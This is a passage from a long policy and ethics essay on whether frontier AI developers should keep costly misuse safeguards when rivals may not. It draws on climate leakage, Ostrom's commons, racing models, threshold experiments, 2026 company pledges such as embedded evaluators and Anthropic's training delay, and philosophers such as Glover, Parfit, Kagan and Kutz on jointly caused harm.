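A change of policy works faster for AI than for emissions. Much of the carbon dioxide in the air will stay there for centuries, so cutting emissions only slows the accumulation. The misuse risk from a closed model, however, should fall soon after its developer restores the safeguards. A temporary lapse is therefore less serious than a similar one in climate policy, unless someone copies the model's weights in the meantime or the lapse leads to a disaster that can't be undone.

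### Leakage

In climate policy, *leakage* means that one country's cuts lead to higher emissions elsewhere. A steelworks may move abroad to avoid a carbon tax, or lower demand for oil in one country may reduce the world price and encourage others to burn more. Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford (2012) compared twelve economic models of climate policy in rich countries and found leakage rates between 5% and 19%, with an average of 12%. At the average rate, a cut of 100 tonnes lowers the world total by 88 tonnes.

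The same calculation works for AI safeguards. In the earlier example of five unguarded models, each company serves a fifth of the misusers and so accounts for 1.8 of the 9 percentage points of added risk. If one company adds perfect safeguards and all its misusers switch to rivals, total risk stays the same and leakage is 100%. If 20% of them stay, total risk falls by 0.36 points and leakage is 80%. Leakage is close to zero for accidents during a company's own testing, because rivals don't become more careless when one company becomes more careful. It could exceed 100% if strict safeguards drive ordinary users to a much more harmful chatbot.

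Leakage is thus a better excuse for weak misuse safeguards than for most climate inaction, but governments can reduce it. The European Union charges importers for the carbon in some goods, so a factory gains less by moving abroad. A government could similarly require the same safeguards of every model on its market, including foreign ones, though this would do little about models that users download and run privately.

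Good practice can also spread. Countries that subsidised solar panels helped make them cheaper for everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims a comparable effect for safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In the prisoner's dilemma above, a firm that gained more than 2 in recruits and customers by keeping its safeguard would keep it without enforcement.

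This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei's evidence is his own experience running a company that benefits if people believe it. He acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. If the race towards superintelligence adds more risk than the safety race removes, the leakage is worse than it looks from recruitment alone.

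### Ostrom's conditions among AI developers

From cases such as Törbel, Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting commons tended to share. AI developers fully meet none of them.

| Ostrom's condition | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Weak: the leaders are easy to name, but nobody controls who joins them |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Weak: each company draws its own capability lines |
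| A say for most of the people whom the rules affect | Partial: companies write the rules, and the public has little say |
| Monitors who answer to the users or are users themselves | Just beginning, with outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated violations | None for breaking a voluntary pledge |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | No obvious forum for disputes between companies |
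| Governments that let users make their own rules | Uncertain, because of antitrust law |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Early: an industry body and a planned US–China hotline for incidents |

Törbel's villagers also had advantages that rules alone can't provide. They knew one another, expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture, and could try a rule for a few summers before changing it. AI companies change their products every few months, and a single failure could be too large to learn from.

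The antitrust problem is unusual because the law generally discourages competitors from cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists restrictions on output, division of markets and the exchange of sensitive information among the possible concerns. Two companies that jointly postponed a model could appear to be restricting supply to protect their profits. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win, and proposes legal safe harbours for safety work. However, companies could use such exemptions to keep out new competitors.

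In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) describe four ways to arrange a joint pause after a model shows dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire one auditor and all pause if any participant's model fails its tests, or be legally required to test and pause. The shared auditor suits the assurance game, because each developer learns from the same source that the others must also act on the result. Only the legal requirement clearly suits a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by continuing while the others pause.

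A bond is an intermediate solution. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public register in which companies would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. They could deposit money that they would lose if they broke those commitments. In the five-firm prisoner's dilemma, each firm would have to deposit more than 2. Mengesha argues that companies will prepare too little for such emergencies on their own because preparation is a public good: everyone benefits but only a few pay. For the same reason, they seem unlikely to volunteer a large enough bond.

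### More teams and more judgements

The number of developers can affect how careful each one is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI would be safe. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

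In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ. A team's caution benefits it only when it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Extra caution also lowers its chance of winning, at a cost of es/μ. The team stops adding safety when these are equal, so every team chooses:

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

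With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity is only 0.2, five teams take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. In this example, adding teams raises the risk only if each team cares enough about who wins.

Risk can rise when the teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the average risk rises from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. The model has only one winner and one moment of danger, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they show why transparency doesn't always help. According to Infobae, Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A company may be more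 willing to keep its own safeguards if it sees that a rival has good ones, but less willing if it sees that the rival is just behind.

More developers can also raise the risk without any rivalry, because more people get to make the same decision. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people who can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Some will misjudge its value, and the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

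For example, suppose five developers are each considering whether to publish the weights of a model with the same new ability. Publishing would do net harm of 1 unit, but each developer's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking that publishing would do net good. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 58%, and with ten developers it rises to 82%. Once the most optimistic developer has published, the others can truthfully say that they would add little harm by publishing too.

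If the five published only when at least three of them were in favour, the chance of this mistake would fall to 3%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce it to about one in 10,000, but 58% of the time it would also block a publication with a true benefit of 1 unit. A majority rule does better in this example. The curse is weaker when developers rely on the same tests and make the same errors, but a vote then also corrects fewer mistakes.

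### Experiments on avoiding a shared disaster

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people would pay to prevent a shared loss. They divided students into thirty groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a group account. If the group reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, all six lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

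A student who paid an equal share kept €20. If nobody paid, each would keep an average of €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Cooperation was clearly worthwhile at 90%, yet only five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten succeeded at 50%, and none did at 10%. A high, well-understood risk helped but didn't make cooperation reliable, even in groups of six where everyone knew the target.

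In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of ten to contribute enough to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Some groups knew they needed 150 of a possible 200 units, while others knew only that the requirement lay between 100 and 200. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse. In a later experiment (2014), they found that groups often succeeded when uncertainty about the threshold was small but almost always failed when it was large.

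The five-firm games show why. In the assurance game, a single weakening is certain to cause the loss of 5. Now suppose the firms think the loss is equally likely to occur after one, two, three, four or five weakenings. Each weakening then has a one in five chance of triggering the loss, so it adds 1 to every firm's expected loss. Weakening still saves a firm 3, so whatever the others do, a firm gains 2 on average by weakening. The possible loss is the same, but uncertainty about the threshold has turned the assurance game into exactly the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section.

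Mengesha applies these findings to AI and attributes the collapse to doubt about what others will do. That doubt is part of the cause, but in the example above a firm would weaken its safeguards even if it could observe every rival, so inspections alone wouldn't solve the problem. The uncertain version is probably closer to developers' situation, because they disagree on where dangerous ability begins and have no reliable estimate of how many weakly guarded models would cause a catastrophe.

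A precise agreed limit could help, but precision alone is not enough. In the laboratory, crossing the threshold itself caused the loss. Nothing has to happen when a model's perplexity falls below, say, 0.70, so developers would lose by crossing that line only if customers, rivals or governments responded. The experiments also used students playing for small sums, with no outsiders to harm and no market to win. They are useful evidence of how people respond to an uncertain threshold, but weak evidence of how often companies would cooperate.

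### What companies did in 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The statement, which now has 1,171 signatures, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they don't call for a pause.

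Amodei and Pachocki both signed, so the signatories' own companies put some of this pressure on one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports considerable disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning over panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Firms in an assurance game need common knowledge, since each has to know that the others are willing and that they know the same about it, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

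OpenAI's chief scientist signed, but the company's public response was more reserved. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes the company as believing the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". By September the leaders of both companies had gone further.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to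 giving evaluators this access. Amodei considered the evaluators essential for verifying any later promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders set out what would make such arrangements credible. They say evaluators should control what they publish, disclose the access they receive, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment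 that depends on their findings.

Altman's quick reply fits an assurance game, where one company's public commitment makes it safer for another to follow. But it isn't strong evidence of one, because evaluators cost far less than delaying a model. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might also match an inexpensive promise and then deliver as little as possible, so what the companies did next is more informative.

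Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and model architecture details.

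On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI didn't mention that promise and presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies had voluntarily signed in September. Mowshowitz later concluded that Anthropic hadn't delivered full employee-like access either, because both companies had intellectual property to protect. Still, within about two months of the pledges, each company was letting outsiders check more than it had before. The meaning of "employee-like" remains disputed, and a company can't verify that a rival has matched its commitment if the two define the term differently.

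Limits on pace made less progress. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Pachocki published his plan for common limits on 22 November with Altman's support. A day later, Infobae had found no signed agreement and no public response from other developers.

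Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for an agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the main training of the company's next flagship model. He said no safety incident had caused the delay and Anthropic would extend it if its security work hadn't progressed enough by January. The company had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei said this wait could become longer.

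A simple prisoner's dilemma predicts that no company will do this, so the delay counts against the claim that competition makes all unilateral restraint impossible. But it is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for part of it, a kind of leakage inside one company. Anthropic could also afford to wait better than most, because it had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing eleven days earlier. Better security and safer models also benefit Anthropic directly, so it has a reason to spend six weeks on them whatever its rivals do.

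Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. UA.News doesn't report a matching delay at OpenAI. Amodei now argues that voluntary steps will not be enough and that only a law can ensure all companies comply. His proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI's role in improving itself and the overall pace of development.

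## Moral responsibility for jointly caused harm

Without a law or a binding agreement, each developer has to decide for itself how careful to be. Its safeguards may do little to reduce misuse if its rivals sell equally capable models without them. Moral philosophers have argued about situations like this for decades, usually with examples such as polluters, firing squads and people who buy chicken. Most accept that people can do wrong together, but they disagree about what this means for a member of the group whose own act changed nothing.

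### Someone else would do it

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, observed that few people take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. But anyone who judges acts only by their consequences will find it hard to refute. Glover also distinguished between two claims that people often confuse: that an act makes no *significant* difference, and that it makes no difference at all.

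*Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on Glover's essay, explains that the claim about significance often rests on what Glover called a size illusion. A donation that saves one person hardly affects a famine, but it matters a great deal to that person. A developer could fall for the same illusion if its safeguards would remove only 4% of the misuse risk, which meant 360 expected deaths a year in the earlier example.

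In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat a hundred baked beans each. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. In the second, each takes one bean from every plate, which still adds up to one lunch per bandit. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concluded that when tiny harms add up, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, not zero.

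Glover treated an *absolute threshold* differently. Once a candidate has a majority, for example, further votes don't affect who wins. Glover held that an act past such a threshold isn't wrong if it has no other effects. But he warned that such acts often do have other effects. A party that loses a few votes may look hopeless and lose more at the next election, a process he called a spiral.

Accidents at AI companies and harms to their users are like Glover's beans, because each company adds its own. Misuse of substitutable models is closer to an absolute threshold, because the first unguarded model gives attackers what they need. On Glover's view, it might therefore not be wrong to release a fifth unguarded model if doing so has no other effects. That condition is hard to meet, because a company that drops its safeguards after others have done so makes it easier for the next company to do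 the same, and loses credibility when it asks governments for stricter rules.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a more personal example of the excuse in 1973. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reprints it in shortened form. George is a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the job will still exist if he refuses it, and it would likely go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. If only outcomes matter, George should probably accept.

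Bernard Williams objected to the reasoning behind this answer, but did not claim that the answer must be wrong. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains, he objected that the reasoning gives George's deepest commitments no more weight than anyone else's. He thought that a person's own actions have a special importance to him that the things he fails to prevent do not. This is a good reason for an engineer to turn down a job at an AI company, even if the company would fill it within a week. It is harder to apply to the company, which has no conscience apart from those of the people who run it.

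The excuse is also weaker for AI developers than for George, because he would keep someone else out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, whereas the AI frontier has no fixed number of places. A sixth developer doesn't push out the fifth unless it uses engineers and chips that an existing developer would otherwise have had. If it raises new money and builds new data centres, it mostly adds to what the others are doing. "Someone else would do it" is then true but irrelevant, because the other developers will continue whether or not the sixth joins them.

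### Parfit on shares and sets

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit says one mistake is to think that each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group achieves. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them all by standing on a platform to raise a lift, and four are ready to do so. A fifth person could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. If five people share the credit for a hundred lives, the fifth gets credit for twenty by joining, which looks better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so by joining, the fifth would let ten people die without saving anyone extra.

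A person's share can also understate the difference they make. Suppose there are only four possible rescuers, all four are needed to raise the lift, and one of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere. That person's share of the hundred miners is twenty-five, so counting shares favors leaving. But the lift won't rise without them, so fifty more people would die if they left than if they stayed. Parfit concluded that someone deciding what to do should compare the whole outcome of each option and ignore shares.

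This matters for a developer with a limited safety budget. Suppose it can either add perfect misuse safeguards or cut the chance of an accident in its own laboratories by half a percentage point, and its four rivals have no safeguards. Dividing the 9 points of misuse risk equally makes it responsible for 1.8, so the safeguards look like the better choice, although they would prevent nothing. If the four rivals already had safeguards, the developer's own would remove all 9 points, and it should choose them even over a project that would cut its accident risk by 3 points. Its equal share is 1.8 points in both cases, so the share is a poor guide to what the developer should do next, though it may be a fair basis for dividing a bill.

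Ignoring shares creates its own problem, which Parfit illustrated with two killers. X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. Neither made the outcome worse, given what the other did. If only the effects of single acts matter, neither did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit called considering only those effects a second mistake, and proposed that an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By this principle, five companies with unguarded models may each be acting wrongly, even though each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing.

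Parfit's thought experiment about harmless torturers extends the point to effects that nobody can feel. A thousand torturers used to have one victim each, and turned a switch a thousand times until the victim's pain was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each torturer was acting as wrongly as in the past. One explanation is that imperceptible increases in pain are real and add up to a large amount. The other, which he considered less controversial, is that the torturers inflict the suffering together.

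In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, written after the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore slight harms to very large numbers of people, but found his three main arguments for this highly questionable. The dispute matters most for diffuse effects of AI, such as chatbots that make millions of people slightly worse at checking facts. It matters less for weapons, because an attack either happens or it doesn't.

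Parfit also considered it a mistake to ignore very small chances when the stakes are high or people take the same chance many times. If nuclear engineers ignored any component with a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophic failure, and many reactors each had many such components, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon. A similar rule would be dangerous in AI, because five developers who each made ten releases and dismissed any increase in risk below 0.1 percentage points could together add almost 5 points without ever discussing it.

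### Who belongs to the set

If an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set, we need a way to tell which acts belong. The victim of the two killers, X and Y, would have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y.

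With five unguarded models, the smallest group consists of all five companies, because attackers would use any unguarded model that remained. If four companies have perfect safeguards, the group is just the fifth company. When safeguards are unequal, each part of the harm has its own group, and the Shapley value divides the risk among these same groups. Parfit's rule identifies the members but doesn't imply that they are equally to blame.

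The rule may be too broad. If an attacker uses only one of the five unguarded models, the companies that made the other four are still in the smallest group, because the attacker would otherwise have used one of theirs. Their models would have made safeguards on the first one pointless, but they played no part in the attack. Someone who thinks responsibility requires an actual causal contribution would leave those four companies out.

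The rule also depends on what a company would have done in other circumstances. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks someone into drinking poison, and Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison works. If Y would have killed the victim anyway, X and Y are both in the group. But suppose Y does it only because the victim is already about to die painfully and the killing is an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else. In that case, the victim would have lived if X alone had acted differently, so Y isn't in the group. Parfit thought Y did the right thing in this case.

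Suppose a company removes its safeguards after a rival has released an equally capable model without any. If it would have removed them anyway to save money, both companies belong to the group. If it removed them only because of the rival's release, the rival alone could have prevented the harm. This somewhat supports policy clauses that let a company respond to careless competitors. But outsiders can rarely know what a company would otherwise have done, and Y had a much better reason than saving money. If all five companies remove their safeguards at once because each expects the others to, no single company could have prevented the harm, and all five are in the group again.

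Sometimes there is no single smallest group. Suppose five companies all have unguarded models, and the authorities can watch the users of two such models but not three. Any three companies could solve the problem by adding safeguards. There are ten such groups, and each company belongs to six. Parfit recognised that such cases need a further rule. He said that someone has no moral reason to join a group doing good if it is already large enough, since another pint of water poured into a full cart only spills. He did not similarly excuse someone who joins a group that is already doing all the harm it can. That asymmetry needs a justification, because the extra person makes no difference in either case.

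Other philosophers questioned the appeal to groups on similar grounds. As *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) recounts, Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, need not avoid Parfit's supposed second mistake. Ben Eggleston thought that Parfit's position made mere participation morally important, which he considered inconsistent with rejecting shares.

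Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unpublished draft that he labelled very rough. He now held that a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does, when acts are judged by their actual effects. Blame depends instead on what each person knew and intended. If the two killers didn't know about each other, both are to blame for attempted murder. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each was wrong to agree, because agreeing made the other more likely to shoot.

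The difficult case is when people have no agreement and each knows what the others will do. Parfit answered that if the better act requires no sacrifice, each person should choose it as long as there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. If it does require a sacrifice, the person has to weigh that sacrifice against the chance that enough others will join.

This version is easier to apply to AI companies than the original. A company that removes its safeguards without checking what its rivals do is like the killer who doesn't know about the second gun, and is no less to blame if a rival's actions would have been enough to cause the harm anyway. If five companies agree to relax their safeguards, each is at fault for the agreement. A company that acts alone and knows its rivals' safeguards are weak should still keep any safeguard that costs it nothing. Whether it should keep an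 expensive one depends on how likely its rivals are to improve theirs.

### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) argued that ordinary reasoning about uncertain consequences can handle cases of jointly caused harm without appealing to groups. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens a farm raises, but a purchase that brings the day's total to a multiple of 25 adds 25. A customer who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing this. The expected effect is therefore one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. If that suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal, as Kagan assumes, the customer shouldn't buy the chicken.

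If a developer drops its misuse safeguards when all four rivals have good ones, its model adds the whole 9 points. This case is the equivalent of the 25th chicken. A developer that doesn't know how many rivals have good safeguards, and treats every number from zero to four as equally likely, would put the chance of this case at 1 in 5, so the expected increase is 1.8 points. This equals the developer's Shapley value, which averages over the same five possibilities.

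The developer usually knows more than that. The table assumes that the developer's rivals decide independently, that an attack would kill 100,000 people on average, and that the safeguards cost $300 million a year.

| Chance that each rival has good safeguards | Chance that all four do | Expected risk added by dropping safeguards | Expected deaths a year | Cost of safeguards per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
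| 80% | 41% | 3.7 points | 3,690 | About $80,000 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.56 points | 563 | About $530,000 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.0009 points | 0.9 | About $330 million |

In the first two rows, Kagan's argument is strong enough to convince most people. In the last row, the safeguards still have positive expected value, but the company could almost certainly save more lives by spending the money on something else.

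Kagan accepted that his argument fails when people know their act will change nothing. If a customer learned that the day's total would be exactly 67 chickens, Kagan would not object to the purchase, because it would make no difference. Shoppers never have this information, but a developer sometimes comes close. It can download a rival's open-weight model, test it and find that it is equally capable and has no working safeguards. Kagan's argument is therefore weakest where a developer has the best evidence about its rivals. Even then, the developer's own release could add to the harm if the test missed something or if some misusers don't know about the other model.

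Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, also criticized Kagan's argument as it applies to ordinary shoppers. He denied that one purchase can be expected to have the average effect of all purchases, because real supply chains have waste and spare stock that absorb small changes in demand. If a shop always orders 100 chickens, sells between 60 and 80, and would order more only if sales passed 95, the chance that one customer triggers a larger order is close to zero, far below 1 in 25. Norcross, who had defended the same view as Kagan, replied that such complications do not defeat the argument.

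Budolfson's objection is a good reason not to use averages for AI. The average company in the example accounts for 1.8 points, but the expected effect in the table ranges from twice that to almost nothing, depending on the rivals. One company's restraint makes little difference when many unguarded models are available, just as one customer's makes little difference when sellers have spare stock. The objection shows that a developer has to estimate its effect from facts about rivals and misusers, as attempted in the earlier section on misuse, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

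In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky disputed his claim that jointly caused harms must always have a trigger. In Kagan's version of the torture case, a victim says he isn't in pain with no switches on, and says he is with a thousand on. If every switch felt exactly like the one before it, his answer could never change. Since it does, Kagan argued, at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, and each torturer has some chance of controlling it. Nefsky compared this to the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. The description changes somewhere along the series, but this doesn't prove that a particular grain or switch makes a morally important difference.

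Expected value may be unable to explain what is wrong with contributing to some gradual harms. For instance, public trust in AI companies might decline through a hundred small disappointments, none of them decisive. In a 2017 paper, Nefsky suggested that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference. Roughly, it can help as long as too few people acting that way could still be part of the reason the outcome doesn't happen. One company's safeguards could help in this sense while its rivals are still deciding what to do. Once someone has published an unguarded model of equal ability, those safeguards can no longer help to keep that ability away from attackers, although they may still help with the next generation of models.

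### From Sunday drives to complicity

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended a more permissive view in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He asked whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car for fun on a sunny Sunday, given that climate change is a serious problem. He considered a long list of moral principles and found none that could show the drive to be wrong. One drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any climate harm. He concluded that governments have the main duty to fix the problem and individuals should press them to do so.

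Sinnott-Armstrong's own counterexample suggests that adding little to a total does not necessarily excuse a developer. If three people are enough to push a car with a passenger locked inside over a cliff, and five are already pushing, a sixth person's push is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, just like a Sunday drive. Sinnott-Armstrong nevertheless counted the push as a cause, because the person intends the harm and because pushing cars off cliffs is unusual. Sunday drives are ordinary, and people who take them mean no harm.

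Like the driver, a developer doesn't intend harm. But releasing models with dangerous abilities is hardly ordinary conduct, since only a handful of companies do it. The driver's emissions would also be harmless if nobody else emitted anything, whereas one unguarded model could add 9 points of risk on its own. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument therefore excuses an AI company much less than it excuses a motorist. His conclusion about governments still applies. Anthropic's old footnote on careless rivals was similar, because it allowed weaker safeguards but also required the company to press for regulation.

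Christopher Kutz took nearly the opposite position in *Complicity* (2000), rejecting the idea that people are accountable only for the difference they make. In the 1945 bombing of Dresden, one of his examples, many of the aircrews dropped their bombs on a city that was already burning. No single crew made much difference, but each took part in destroying the city. Kutz argued that people who intend to do their part in what a group does share accountability for it, regardless of how much difference their own contribution makes.

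Five competing developers don't fit this principle well. They have no common plan, and each would be glad if the other four failed. They also don't share the aims of the people who misuse their models. Kutz's principle applies better within a single company, where engineers, managers and investors knowingly work on the same product. It applies to an engineer even if the team would have finished the product without her. It would also apply to rivals that agreed to relax their safeguards. Kutz thought people could bear some responsibility for harms that involve no shared plan, such as environmental damage, but his argument for this is less direct.

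Katz, writing on consumers in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, also finds it difficult to see a purchase as joining a group action. Katz argues instead that a purchase contributes causally to a wrong even when the outcome is massively overdetermined. One problem is that the contribution is tiny, but this is less of a problem in the case of AI companies. If an attacker spends weeks getting help from one company's model, that model's contribution may be large even if another model could have helped just as much. On this view, the company can't call its part negligible, and companies whose models the attacker never used bear much less responsibility.

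### The more careful participant

The most serious defence of a developer with dangerous models is that the developer changes the outcome for the better, because if careful companies stop, the least careful ones will lead the field. Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain its 2026 policy.

*George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021) discusses the suggestion that George should keep quiet about his objections to a weapons research job so that he gets it instead of someone more eager. He could then do good by working slowly and reluctantly. A frontier AI developer can't rely on this version of the argument, because it has to build highly capable models to stay at the frontier. It needs to do good in some other way, such as spreading better safety practices, discovering flaws that others then fix, or persuading governments to act.

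Whether this works depends on the facts and can easily go either way. Suppose four rivals each have a 2% annual risk of a catastrophic accident, and a fifth company, with a 1% risk, considers entering the field.

| Situation | Chance of at least one accident a year |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 7.8% |
| It enters, and its rivals don't change | 8.7% |
| It enters, and its example lowers each rival's risk to 1.7% | 7.6% |
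| It enters, and competition raises each rival's risk to 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Its example lowers rivals' risk to 1.7%, but it then lets its own rise to 2% | 8.5% |

A company can be more careful than average and still make the world more dangerous. The company in the second row is twice as careful as its rivals, but it adds a risk and removes none. To leave the total risk unchanged, it would have to lower each rival's risk by about an eighth. It also has to count any risk it adds by speeding up the race or helping rivals copy its models. It can weigh benefits outside the table, such as medical research, against these risks, but only to the extent that its rivals wouldn't have provided them.

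Nobody has good estimates of these effects, and the defence is attractive to anyone who would become rich by staying in business. Five companies can each sincerely believe they are more careful than whoever would replace them. If each enters the field for that reason, the result is five developers and a faster race.

Even if the defence succeeds, it justifies only the company's presence, not everything the company does while present. A doctor at an understaffed clinic may save many lives by staying, but this is no reason for her to stop washing her hands. When a developer considers weakening a safeguard, the relevant alternative is usually to stay in business and keep the safeguard. In the table, the company lowers the risk to 7.6% by entering and then raises it to 8.5% by becoming careless, at which point its presence does more harm than good. If its good example had had more influence,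 its presence might still have been beneficial overall, but the carelessness would have been just as unnecessary.

The defence could justify a weaker safeguard only if the company showed that it can't stay at the frontier with the stronger one, that no cheaper measure would do nearly as well, and that its continued presence prevents more harm than the weakening causes. This matches Parfit's poison case, in which Y acts rightly because the death was the unavoidable side effect of saving another life. Most decisions about safeguards don't meet these conditions. For example, a safeguard that costs 1% of revenue would make a successful company slightly less profitable but is unlikely to drive it out of business.

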